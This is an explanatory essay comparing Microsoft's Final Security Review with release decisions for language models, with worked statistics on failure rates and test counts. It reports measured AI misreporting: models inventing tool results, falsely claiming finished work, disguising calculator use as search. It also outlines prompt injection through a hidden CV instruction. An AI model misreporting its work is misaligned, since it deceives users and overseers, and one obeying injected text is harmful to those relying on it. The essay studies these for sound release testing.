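# Release decisions for AI models compared with Microsoft's Final Security Review

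## What does it mean to approve software or a model for release?

Release approval is the decision to give a finished product to its users. In software, it usually comes at the end of development, after testing, and a mistake is serious because a missed flaw reaches every customer at once. Microsoft made security a formal part of the decision with its Final Security Review (FSR), which the company's central security team conducted and software had to complete before release. The review closed the development phases of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, date its introduction to late 2002 and early 2003.

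Companies that develop large language models face a similar decision before each launch. A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts, and very little of it comes from rules a programmer wrote. The model being considered for release is called the candidate model. The two decisions have much the same form on paper, but they differ in what the developer can do about a failure found in testing.

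### The parts of a release gate

A release gate is a checkpoint that a product must pass before it goes to users, either by meeting stated conditions or by having someone with authority waive them. It needs evidence, a criterion for judging that evidence, a person or body that decides, and a rule for what happens when the product falls short, without which the gate is only advisory.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small release gate for an application built on a language model. Every new build runs through a set of test cases. It must resolve the user's request in at least 80% of them, keep the context of a long research conversation in at least 90%, and pass at least 95% of the safety checks. The test results are the evidence for the release decision, and these percentages are the criterion. The developers based the percentages on their own earlier use of the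 product, as a compromise between stability and speed of release.

Who sets these thresholds, and when, matters as much as their values. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that when a company adopts generative AI, the business owner, the model's owner and a separate risk function agree on the thresholds before anyone sees the results. This removes the temptation to relax them after a disappointing test. If the results are too uncertain for a yes or no, the testers collect more samples.

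### A defect in a file parser

A parser is the part of a program that reads a file and works out what is in it. It copies data into buffers, which are fixed-size blocks of memory. In a buffer overrun, the program writes more data than the buffer can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. By choosing the excess data carefully, an attacker can take over the machine.

Microsoft (2004) rated as critical a buffer overrun in the Windows component that processes JPEG pictures. A JPEG file may contain a comment, preceded by a number giving its length. That length includes the two bytes of the number itself, so the parser subtracted two to get the amount of text to copy, but it did this before checking the number. If a malicious file gave the length as zero, the result was minus two, which was treated as a positive number, roughly 4.3 billion. The parser then tried to copy about four gigabytes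 into a much smaller buffer.

This flaw is in a specific place in the code, so a programmer can add a check before the subtraction and confirm that the parser now rejects the malicious file. The programmer can then add that file to the tests for every later version, in case the flaw returns. Such repairs can often be described in a phrase. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-43300* (2025) records a related flaw in Apple's handling of image files, which Apple says it fixed with "improved bounds checking".

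A fix that can be described briefly may still take months to release. US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Animated Cursor Buffer Overflow* (2007) describes a similar flaw in how Windows, from Windows 2000 to Vista, read animated mouse pointer files. In *An inside look into building and releasing MS07-017*, Reavey (2007) explained to customers why the fix had taken three months. The security company Determina reported the flaw on 20 December 2006. Microsoft's staff spent January and February looking for related flaws, and February and March building and testing an update that fixed seven reported vulnerabilities. At one point, the tests had found more than 80 potential issues with the update itself.

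So a software fix can break something elsewhere, and retesting takes substantial work. But somebody could investigate and close each of those 80 issues separately. Reavey wrote that by the release date, one minor quality issue was left, and a hotfix for it was ready.

### A failure that is a rate

A hypothetical candidate model is an assistant that can search, run code and send messages. In 1 of every 2,000 tasks, it misreports its own actions, for instance by telling the user that it ran the tests when it ran nothing.

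An engineer can't trace the false report to a faulty line of code, because the code that runs the model works as its programmers intended. The same billions of numbers produced both the false report and the 1,999 accurate ones. The engineer also can't count on reproducing the failure, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

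Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave a small open model the same prompts 100 times each. The model failed in about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0, where responses should be least random, and in about 7.6% at temperature 1. In further runs with four models, some prompts drew a refusal on one attempt and compliance on the next under the same settings.

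The prompts were about safety and security risks, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. In a short test with three attempts per prompt, most prompts produced no failures, but several produced one every time. Some model failures are therefore nearly as repeatable as a software bug. For the rest, a clean rerun is little evidence of a fix. At a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, the rerun would almost certainly have been clean even if nothing had changed.

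What the developer can state is a failure rate, the share of interactions, from a stated set of situations, in which the model does something it should not. To estimate it the developer runs an evaluation, which is a set of test situations together with a way of scoring what the model does in them. The scoring falls to a grader, the person or model that labels each output as acceptable or as a failure. (Engineers also use the word for pieces of ordinary code that do the same job.)

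A measured failure rate always includes the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an assistant that ends its work with the message "Your flight has been booked". The task has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database, so a grader that reads only the message would pass every run in which the assistant falsely reports success. Graders can also fail good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better.

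A threshold is the failure rate, or other measured value, beyond which the developer will not release the model. Suppose the developer has set it at 1 in 1,000. The candidate, which misreports its actions in 1 of 2,000 tasks, passes, provided the evaluation was large enough for the confidence bounds to separate the two rates. Yet if users give the model a million tasks a day, it will misreport its actions about 500 times a day, and the developer knows this on the day of release. These expected failures are part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing, repair and safeguards, and that someone accepts by releasing the model.

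### The set of situations behind a rate

A model's failure rate depends on the situations in which it is measured, and sometimes differs enormously between them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the model produced disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.11%. On OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had previously drawn bad replies from models, it did so in 6.7% of cases, about 60 times as often. For hateful content, the rate was about 150 times as high on the Challenging Prompts as in ordinary traffic. Help with non-violent crime showed the opposite pattern, with no failures on the Challenging Prompts and about 11 per 100,000 replies in ordinary traffic.

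None of these is the model's "true" rate. The figures for hard prompts describe behaviour under provocation, and those for traffic describe what only some users met, because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, API traffic and any conversation with a file attached. Excluding conversations with files is a large omission for a model that misreports its work on people's files. The 95% safety pass rate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* needs the same caution. The paper presents it as near-zero tolerance, but it lets 1 test in 20 fail, and whether that is alarming depends on how severe the tests are.

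The description should also include the unit in which failures are counted, such as replies or conversations. If failures are independent, a model that fails in 1 of 2,000 replies will fail at least once in about 1 of 100 twenty-reply conversations.

### Retraining moves rates

If the candidate is over the threshold, the developer can train it further, say on examples of accurate reporting. Training adjusts numbers that produce all of the model's behaviour, not only the false reports, so other behaviour may shift too. Williams and colleagues counted different kinds of misbehaviour in live traffic for successive OpenAI models, and the rates did not rise and fall together. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies.

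| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work that is not finished | 256 | 259 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 18 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while presenting it as a search | 11 | 35 |

By this measure the invented model, at 50 per 100,000, is rather well behaved. GPT-5.4 misstated tool results in about 1 of 480 replies.

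The table supports the conclusion that a new version can be better on some known failures and worse on others, so a developer has to measure all of them again each time. It does not prove that improvement in one row caused decline in another, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ in many ways, and people used them at different times for different things. With the earlier models in the series, Williams and colleagues found that a rate often changed more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although the reverse was true for the largest changes.

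The false searches in the last row first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports them as the most frequent misaligned behaviour of any model in the comparison. They were fairly rare in GPT-5.2 but three times as common in GPT-5.4, though by then OpenAI had a name for the behaviour and a grader to detect it. If a parser bug came back like this, somebody would normally have undone the fix, and an engineer could find out where.

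Retraining can still bring real gains. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier one, Sol. This is a large improvement, but some flags remained, and OpenAI also put monitoring on all of Astra's tool use for outside customers.

### What the two products have in common, and where they part

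Finite testing cannot show that software or a model is free of flaws. Lipner and Howard called it "clearly" infeasible to find every remaining vulnerability, wrote that the Final Security Review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise", and doubted that any development practice would ever deliver flawless software. Windows Vista went through Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) and still shipped with the animated-cursor flaw. In *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017*, Stone (2007) told customers who asked why that software can only be as secure as its makers can manage at the time. OpenAI makes much the same concession about models in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

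Software and AI models differ in whether developers can remove the failures that testing finds one by one, and whether those failures stay removed. David C made this distinction in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, by comparing two attacks that look alike. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats what a user typed as a command. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a language model will read, such as a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate. No equivalent guarantee exists, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens with no built-in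 boundary between them. Training can make the attack succeed less often, but David C argues that security teams should treat it as a residual risk.

The claim is about current models, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. Even a flaw that can be removed can last a long time. Programmers have known about SQL injection for nearly 30 years, and better habits made it rare only after a decade of break-ins.

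A product can combine a language model with ordinary software, and the software can sometimes stop a failure that training only makes rarer. If a booking page takes its confirmation from the airline's database instead of the model's output, a false "booked" from the model never reaches the customer as a confirmation, however often the model produces one. David C recommends safeguards of this type, which limit what a system can do and don't rely on the model to enforce those limits. He also advises that a language model may be unsuitable for a system if the remaining risk is still too high.

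## How did Microsoft's Final Security Review decide what could ship?

The Final Security Review began as the last step in cleaning up existing code. In January 2002 Bill Gates issued a directive on "Trustworthy Computing", and many of Microsoft's development groups responded with security pushes, according to the introduction to Microsoft's process guidance. In a push, a whole team stopped working on new features and looked for flaws in code it had already written. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, reported that the Windows server developers halted other work for 10 to 12 weeks. Bekker (2002), in *Exchange 2000 SP3 Posted*, described an eight-week review of Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail server. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft repeatedly put the cost at $200 million and the delay at about a year, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Server 2003 Gets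 First Patch* (2003).

The pushes came when the software was already complete and in user testing. Lipner and Howard call this timing a historical accident, since Windows Server 2003 happened to have reached that stage. They came to think it was good timing anyway, because reviewers saw the finished code together with old code that nobody had changed for years.

The Secure Windows Initiative (SWI), a central security team that Microsoft had set up well before the pushes, then did the first Final Security Review on Windows Server 2003. The product went on sale on 24 April 2003. The review significantly affected its default configuration, meaning which features run when a customer first installs it.

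Microsoft launched the full SDL in July 2004, according to Lipner in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, cites Howard's figure that the process was mandatory for about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. In 2005 Lipner and Howard gave games for very young children as an example of software exempt from the rules, but by 2012 appeal to children of 13 and under had become one of the reasons to apply them to a product.

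Product teams could know in advance which requirements they would face. By 2012 Microsoft was publishing new requirements every six months, and a product had to meet those in force on the day its team registered it for review. At release it also had to meet every requirement more than a year old, so a slow project could face some that were published after it registered. The security engineers could also add a requirement at any time if a new kind of attack appeared.

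### The steps of the review

Lipner and Howard wrote that the purpose of the review was to settle whether a product was secure enough to ship. The product team supplied documents and people for the review. A security advisor, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy", had followed the project since its planning stage and told the team how large a review to expect.

Microsoft's advice on when to hold the review changed. In 2005, Lipner and Howard placed it two to six months before the software was complete, depending on its scope. *Phase 5*, the release chapter of Microsoft's 2012 process guidance, told teams to schedule it four to six weeks before release and to expect it to last between a few days and six weeks. The later review could perhaps start closer to release because teams had to finish their bug reviews, threat-model reviews and tool runs before it began. In 2002 and 2003, teams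 had squeezed much of that work into the security pushes.

The product team began by filling in a questionnaire, and a member of the security team interviewed them. The answers helped the reviewers decide where to look. Howard's *How Do They Do It?* gives sample questions. Does the component accept connections from users who have not proved who they are? Does any of the code run in the "System" context, which has almost complete control of the machine, and if so, why? Which protocols has the team fuzzed? Fuzzing means feeding a program deliberately damaged input to see whether it breaks, and Microsoft set quotas for it.

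The advisor then read the threat models to check that they were current and that the team had dealt with every known threat. A threat model lists, for each component, what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and what defences are in place. Members of the SWI team considered threat modelling the most important part of the SDL, largely because it keeps programmers from creating some flaws.

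The reviewers next examined the security bugs that the team had deferred or rejected. Lipner and Howard required every review to recheck bugs that had first been labelled as security bugs but lost that label after further analysis. Howard adds bugs marked "won't fix", in case one was a mislabelled security flaw. These checks were needed because a team close to its deadline could relabel security bugs to shorten its list. The reviewers also asked how the product would stand up to vulnerabilities recently found in earlier versions or in competitors' products.

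The advisor checked the results of the security tools, some of which scan source code without running it, and could ask the team to rerun them or run others. For a major version, testers also did penetration testing, which means attacking the product as an intruder would. Microsoft could bring in outside contractors to help.

A team that could not meet an SDL requirement had to ask for an exception, usually well before the review. The advisor could grant it if the overall security risk was "tolerable", but Microsoft set no numerical threshold for this. At the end of the review, the advisor either signed off on the product or gave the team a list of required changes. Microsoft required the advisor's certificate before release.

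### How the bug bar rated a flaw

Reviewers need a common severity scale to judge deferred bugs consistently. Under Microsoft's earlier scale, DREAD, whoever filed a bug scored it from 1 to 10 on five parameters, and the average was its rating. *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010* (Sullivan, 2010) shows the weakness of this method with an invented example in which a developer and a tester score the same SQL injection flaw in a web page for administrators.

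| DREAD parameter | Developer's score | Tester's score |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 5 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 10 |
| Exploitability | 2 | 10 |
| Affected users | 1 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 3.8 | 10 |

The tester and the developer gave the same reason for their damage score, that an attacker could read and alter the product's database, but still ended up five points apart. The team would certainly have fixed the flaw before release if the tester had found it first, but there was a good chance that it would have shipped if the developer had.

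A table called the bug bar replaced these scores. The person filing the bug chooses its effect from a short list, which includes tampering with data, disclosing information, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights an attacker should not have). They then answer a few questions about scope, such as whether the flaw is on a server or a user's own machine, and whether the attacker has to log in. The table gives a rating of Critical, Important, Moderate or Low based on these answers.

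Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* gives criteria for rating the flaw in the administrators' page, which runs on a server. If an attacker who has not logged in can use the injection to run code there, the flaw is Critical because it allows elevation of privilege by a remote anonymous user. If the attacker can only alter the database, the effect is tampering. Because the alteration is permanent, the flaw is Important if the page belongs to a "default/common" scenario, which Microsoft defines as a feature that is active out of the box or reaches more than 10% of users. If the page needs special setup and few customers use it, the tampering is only Moderate. But the attacker can also read the database, and if it holds customers' e-mail addresses or card numbers, that disclosure is Important even if the tampering is only Moderate.

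The developer and the tester might still disagree about whether the page is active by default, but they could check by installing the product. The rating in the table doesn't depend on the difficulty of the attack, on which they were eight points apart. Sullivan argues that it shouldn't depend on how close the release date is either, since an attacker will exploit the flaw regardless of when the team found it. A team could rate a bug higher than the table's rating, but not lower.

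The two agreed only on reproducibility, because the attack works every time. The bug bar doesn't include reproducibility. But when a model misreports its work in 1 of 2,000 tasks, the developer mainly has to judge how often the failure occurs. The developer could use a table like Microsoft's to rate how serious a false report is, but not to decide how many are too many.

### Pass, exception or escalation

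Microsoft's 2012 guidance allowed three outcomes. A product passed if its team corrected every issue before release. It passed with exceptions if the team could not meet some requirements but reached a compromise with the advisor, who listed the exceptions and certified everything else. The team then had to log the open issues and correct them in the next release. If the team and the advisor could not agree, the advisor could not approve the product, and the team had to meet the requirements it could or ask higher management for a decision.

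A team that escalated usually had a business reason for not complying. It worked with the advisor on a single report that described the risk and gave the reason for the request. The report normally went for a decision to the executive who ran the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company.

A team could fail the review immediately for its conduct, whatever the state of its code. Examples include leaving out required documentation and claiming that a product was not subject to the SDL when the evidence showed that it was. The most blatant example was claiming a pass that the team did not have and releasing the software without the proper signature. Microsoft always referred such cases to executives.

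### How far the decision was binary

An advisor made a yes-or-no decision on whether to certify each release. The rules did not allow a release to pass with a known vulnerability rated Critical, Important, Moderate or Low.

Taken literally, this would make the bug bar almost irrelevant at release, since a Low flaw would block a product just as a Critical one would. But in the same chapter Microsoft told teams to remove the vulnerabilities that met their own organisation's severity criteria, and to log any "security issues not addressed in the current release". Exceptions may have been meant for unmet procedures, such as failing to run a required tool, and not for known vulnerabilities in the product. That reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase about unaddressed security issues, though, and the chapter doesn't resolve the conflict.

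Online services and business applications also needed a security score of B or above. The chapter does not explain how Microsoft calculated the score, but a pass mark of B implies that a service could go live without the top score. Escalation allowed more leeway, because executives could weigh the risk against the business reason. Howard and Lipner wrote in O'Reilly's *Stage 9*, the opening of the review chapter in their book about the SDL, that the company also had to judge how "egregious" a failure was.

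Lipner and Howard wrote that the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise", referring more to its purpose than to these exceptions. Reviewers couldn't expect to find every remaining vulnerability, but they could give the product team and top management an overall picture of the software's security and how likely it was to withstand attack after release. Lipner and Howard put no number on that likelihood. Estimating it meant making a judgement about flaws nobody had found yet, and an AI developer needs to make a similar judgement about a model.

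One of their suggested release criteria comes closer to a measurement. The team working on a product's next version can require that, for a set period, none of the vulnerabilities outsiders newly report in the version on sale is present in the new code. A clean period is evidence that the team is finding flaws before outsiders do. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of reports, just as the strength of a model's clean test results depends on the number of tests.

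Lipner and Howard's rule for late discoveries came from the same concern about unseen flaws. By the time of the review, threat modelling, code review and fuzzing should already have removed most of the serious flaws, and penetration testing was meant to help determine whether the software was ready. If the testers found many security bugs, Lipner and Howard wanted the team to return to the phase that had let them through and deal with the cause, for example by improving training or tools, rather than just fix the bugs and ship.

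This rule treats the bugs found in the review as a sample of the bugs in the code, so fixing only those does little about the rest. Similarly, if a developer retrains a model only on the prompts it failed in testing, the model may improve on those prompts but still fail on others like them.

Microsoft has since made exceptions more formal. Its current rules, in *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, require each exception to have an expiry date, a repair plan and approval from a manager senior enough for the risk. If the exception expires before the repair is finished, the team must reapply. Teams may never relax a bug bar once they have set it.

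The Final Security Review dates from a period when Microsoft released products every two to three years. Developers of online services can now release new code several times a day, and Microsoft measures security continuously during development. Microsoft still conducts security and privacy reviews of its own online services before release, according to its *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*.

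### Did the process reduce vulnerabilities?

Microsoft's main evidence was the number of security bulletins, the public notices it issues with its security patches. Howard quoted these counts from Gates in a post Microsoft published in 2004.

| Comparison | Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, critical or important bulletins | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
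| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each | 7 | 1 |

A service pack is a collection of fixes for a product already on sale, and the SQL Server and Exchange service packs included the results of security pushes. In their 2005 paper, Lipner and Howard compared periods of 24 months for SQL Server and 18 months for Exchange.

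The Windows figures also vary. Gates's count gives a 78% reduction. Reporting on the 2005 paper, Naraine gave 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a 61% reduction, but didn't state the period or the severity. In an interview published by Microsoft (2005), Howard claimed 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year. All three reductions are large, but they can't all measure the same thing.

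Lipner and Howard first wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims, noting the small samples and short periods. By the end of the same paper, they called the SDL effective. In November 2005, Howard answered the question of whether it worked with "a resounding Yes!", citing a reduction in defects of roughly 50 to 60 percent.

The biggest problem with these figures is the lack of a control group. Microsoft did not sell a version of Windows Server 2003 built without the new process alongside the one it released. Chance is a smaller problem. If each SQL Server bulletin had been equally likely to fall before or after the service pack, the chance of 3 or fewer out of 16 falling after it would be about 1%. For Exchange, the chance of 1 or fewer out of 8 is about 3.5%. These calculations treat the bulletins as independent, which they may not have been.

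Other things changed between the two Windows releases. The Register's *Windows 2000* (2005) recalls that Windows 2000 came out just as more people were becoming interested in security, and that many vulnerabilities followed, a large share of them in Microsoft's web server, IIS. Microsoft issued 100 bulletins across all its products in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Naraine gives 51 for 2003 and 45 for 2004. The total fell by about half between 2000 and 2003, the years the two Windows versions were released. Some of the improvement in Windows may reflect that general decline. But the totals include Windows itself and other products that had been through security pushes, so they can't show what would have happened without the new process.

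A fall in bulletins can also mean that fewer people are looking. Lipner told eWeek that the SDL "has driven security researchers to look elsewhere". He meant this as praise, which is fair if researchers left because flaws had become hard to find. But once they have left, the count stays low even if many flaws remain. The two service packs raise a related doubt, because people may already have found the easier flaws in an ageing product. Redmond Channel Partner's *SP3 Posted for SQL Server 2000* (2003) noted that when the service pack came out, SQL Server 2000 had already been on the market longer than its predecessor had been before it was replaced.

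Microsoft also counted the bulletins itself. The "important" rating did not exist when Windows 2000 came out, so the company re-rated the old bulletins. In Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), Howard answered critics by explaining that the same rules had applied to both products. That was the right method, but the people applying it were measuring their own employer's progress. Bulletins are also a rough measure because one can cover several vulnerabilities, as the animated-cursor update did with seven.

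According to eWeek's *Five Years Later, Windows 2000 Looks Naïve*, Microsoft claimed that the development of Windows 2000 had included security code reviews and an internal penetration-testing team. Comparing it with Windows Server 2003 therefore means comparing a weaker security process with a stronger one. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the Final Security Review, because Windows Server 2003 also benefited from training, code review and a long security push. The first products to go through the complete SDL, including SQL Server 2005, did not come out until November 2005.

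Two further results are harder to explain away. IIS, Microsoft's web server, had been among the worst-affected parts of Windows 2000. Lipner and Howard report that in the two years after Windows Server 2003 went on sale, Microsoft issued only one bulletin for the new version of IIS, for a flaw in a component that customers did not get by default. Microsoft's *Improvements in Office Security* compares old and new versions of Office over the same period, starting in January 2007. Word 2007 had 2 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, while two earlier versions had 11 and 12. PowerPoint 2007 had 1, against 5 for older versions. A general change in researchers' interest can't account for differences between versions on sale at the same time, although researchers may have paid more attention to the older versions if more people used them.

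The SDL probably reduced vulnerabilities, but the evidence doesn't reliably show by how much, or how much of the reduction came from the final review. The time it took is a little clearer. According to InformIT, Lipner estimated that security work took about 20% of the release schedule the first time a product went through the SDL and less than 10% on later passes.

The process did not keep Microsoft secure indefinitely. After hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the e-mail of senior US officials, the federal Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate", according to Asia Times. In November 2023, 19 years after making the SDL mandatory, Microsoft announced a second company-wide security drive. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* says the company committed the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to it.

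## How many tests does a claimed failure rate need?

*Phase 4*, the testing chapter of Microsoft's process guidance, set minimums for fuzzing, which tests a program with damaged inputs. Each parser that might read a file from an untrusted source needed at least 500,000 iterations, each with a damaged file, and at least 250,000 of them had to come after the last bug that met the bug bar. Software for Windows CE and Xbox needed 100,000 iterations after the last such bug, and each network parser had to handle 100,000 malformed packets without an error.

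A run of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on the parser's plausible failure rate on such input. A developer can calculate the limit for an AI model in the same way.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose that a share p of the files a fuzzer can produce would trigger a bug, and that each test uses a file picked at random, independently of the others. The chance that one file triggers nothing is 1 − p, so the chance that n files in a row trigger nothing is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

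p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the bound is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound is about 1.2 in 100,000 with 250,000 clean inputs, and about 3 in 100,000 with 100,000 clean packets.

The 5% is the method's risk of error. If the true rate were at or above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures in a run this long. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

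The bound covers only the files that this fuzzer produces, as the animated-cursor flaw illustrates. According to Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista*, Howard said that Microsoft had fuzzed the cursor code extensively, as the SDL required. A fuzzer of this kind starts from valid files, called templates, and damages them. None of Microsoft's templates had a second "anih" record, and the fuzzer did not duplicate records well enough to make up for it. More iterations from the same templates would have added little. eWeek's *Lets Get Fuzzing* reports that another company, Beyond Security, quickly wrote its own fuzzing module for cursor files and found the flaw "in short order".

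Microsoft later measured how much the choice of templates matters. Opstad (2010), in *Using code coverage to improve fuzzing results*, reports that fewer than 100 of 90,000 JPEG files were enough to exercise all the parser code that the whole collection reached. In a separate comparison, a Microsoft engineer ran two fuzzers for 500,000 iterations each, and both found nearly twice as many issues with a small, well-chosen set of templates as with a large ordinary one. Either set would have met the quota of 500,000, so Microsoft began to require well-chosen templates.

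A low failure rate is also less reassuring for a parser than for a model. An attacker who finds one file that triggers a bug can send the same file to every target, even if random testing would hit the bug only once in a million tries. Most users of a model aren't attackers, so the rate is a fair guide to how often they will encounter the failure.

### Restarting the count after a fix

Microsoft's count of 250,000 starts again after each serious bug. This makes sense because the repaired parser is a different program, and the old results may no longer apply. But the team can make as many attempts as it has time for, and the 5% risk applies only to a single attempt.

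A parser may have so many bugs that each repair leaves its failure rate practically unchanged at 1.2 in 100,000. It then has a 5% chance of completing a run of 250,000 inputs without a failure, and a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. A team that repairs the parser and restarts the run after each failure will eventually get a clean run, after about 1.6 million inputs on average. That isn't many compared with the more than 20 million iterations Microsoft's Office team was completing every weekend, according to Microsoft (2010), though those were presumably spread across many parsers.

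This is a worst case for software, because most repairs lower the failure rate. It is more realistic for a model, because retraining can leave the failure rate unchanged or raise it. If a developer retrains and retests until the model passes, the model will sometimes pass by chance without having improved.

The developer can correct for this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and dividing the 5% among them. With five attempts, each gets 1%, and a bound of 1.2 in 100,000 then requires about 384,000 clean inputs instead of 250,000. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method, called the Bonferroni correction, when testing controllers that learned by trial and error in a simulator. It divides the allowance among the 9 to 15 conditions in each set of tests.

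### From a target rate to a number of tests

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean tests needed to rule out a rate of p or higher:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table gives the results and the number of tests needed if one or two fail. The last column gives the number of failures per day at each rate for a service with 100 million conversations a day.

| Rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Failures per day |
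|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million | 100 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. At 100 million conversations a day, one failure in 100,000 means 1,000 failures a day, and ruling out a higher rate takes almost 300,000 tests without a failure. Rates of roughly this size occur in practice. The behaviours that Williams and colleagues counted in GPT-5.4's traffic occurred between 8 and 259 times per 100,000 replies.

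Public test sets are much smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur looked at had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520. A model that passes all 520 could still fail in up to 0.57% of similar cases, or about 1 in 174. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Passing them all is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of 0.1%. For failures much rarer than 1 in 100,000, Kaur argues that developers need evidence other than larger test sets.

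These numbers are for ruling out a failure rate. Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one takes more tests, because both rates are uncertain. By Kaur's calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model. The same formula gives about 37,000 prompts per model for a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%.

A run without failures is also unlikely if the true failure rate is only a little below the threshold. The hypothetical assistant that misreports its work in 1 of 2,000 tasks fails half as often as a threshold of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it would have only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. A developer who expects a few failures should therefore plan a larger evaluation that allows for them.

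### When some of the tests fail

The exact method for this case, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, extends the same idea. The upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing as few failures as the test produced, or fewer, is 5%. With one failure in n tests, that chance has two parts, for no failures and for exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tests if none fail, 473 if one fails, and 628 if two fail. One failure therefore doesn't have to rule out the candidate model, but it raises the number of tests needed by more than half.

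The developer has to choose the number of tests before starting. Suppose the team plans 299 tests, sees one failure, extends the evaluation to 473, sees a second failure and extends it to 628. Each stage uses a correct number from the table, but a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% would pass at one of the three stages about 9% of the time, not 5%. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding tests only while a pass still looks feasible. This is reasonable, but the developer then has to divide the 5% among the stages, as with restarts.

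The exact method requires more tests as the measured rate gets closer to the threshold. GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 simulated runs with no failures, 306 with ten, or 2,275 with a hundred. In the last case the measured rate is 4.4%, so most of the runs are needed to show that the true rate is below 5%. Even 10,000 runs can be too few. One of their controllers, driving a simulated car, failed in 4.6% of its runs and did not pass, because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.13%. Whether that was the right decision depends on the consequences of holding back an acceptable product.

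### Why ten runs of one prompt are not ten tests

All of these formulas assume independent tests. A developer who needs 2,995 tests might write 300 prompts and run each one 10 times, for 3,000 results. But if a model handles a prompt safely on the first run, it will probably do so on the second, so the second run adds less information than a new prompt would. If every run of a prompt gave the same result, the 3,000 results would contain no more information than 300.

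The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how close the results are to this extreme. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. At 0, two runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and at 1 they always agree. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the resulting loss of precision, which comes from Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For m runs of each prompt:

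design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

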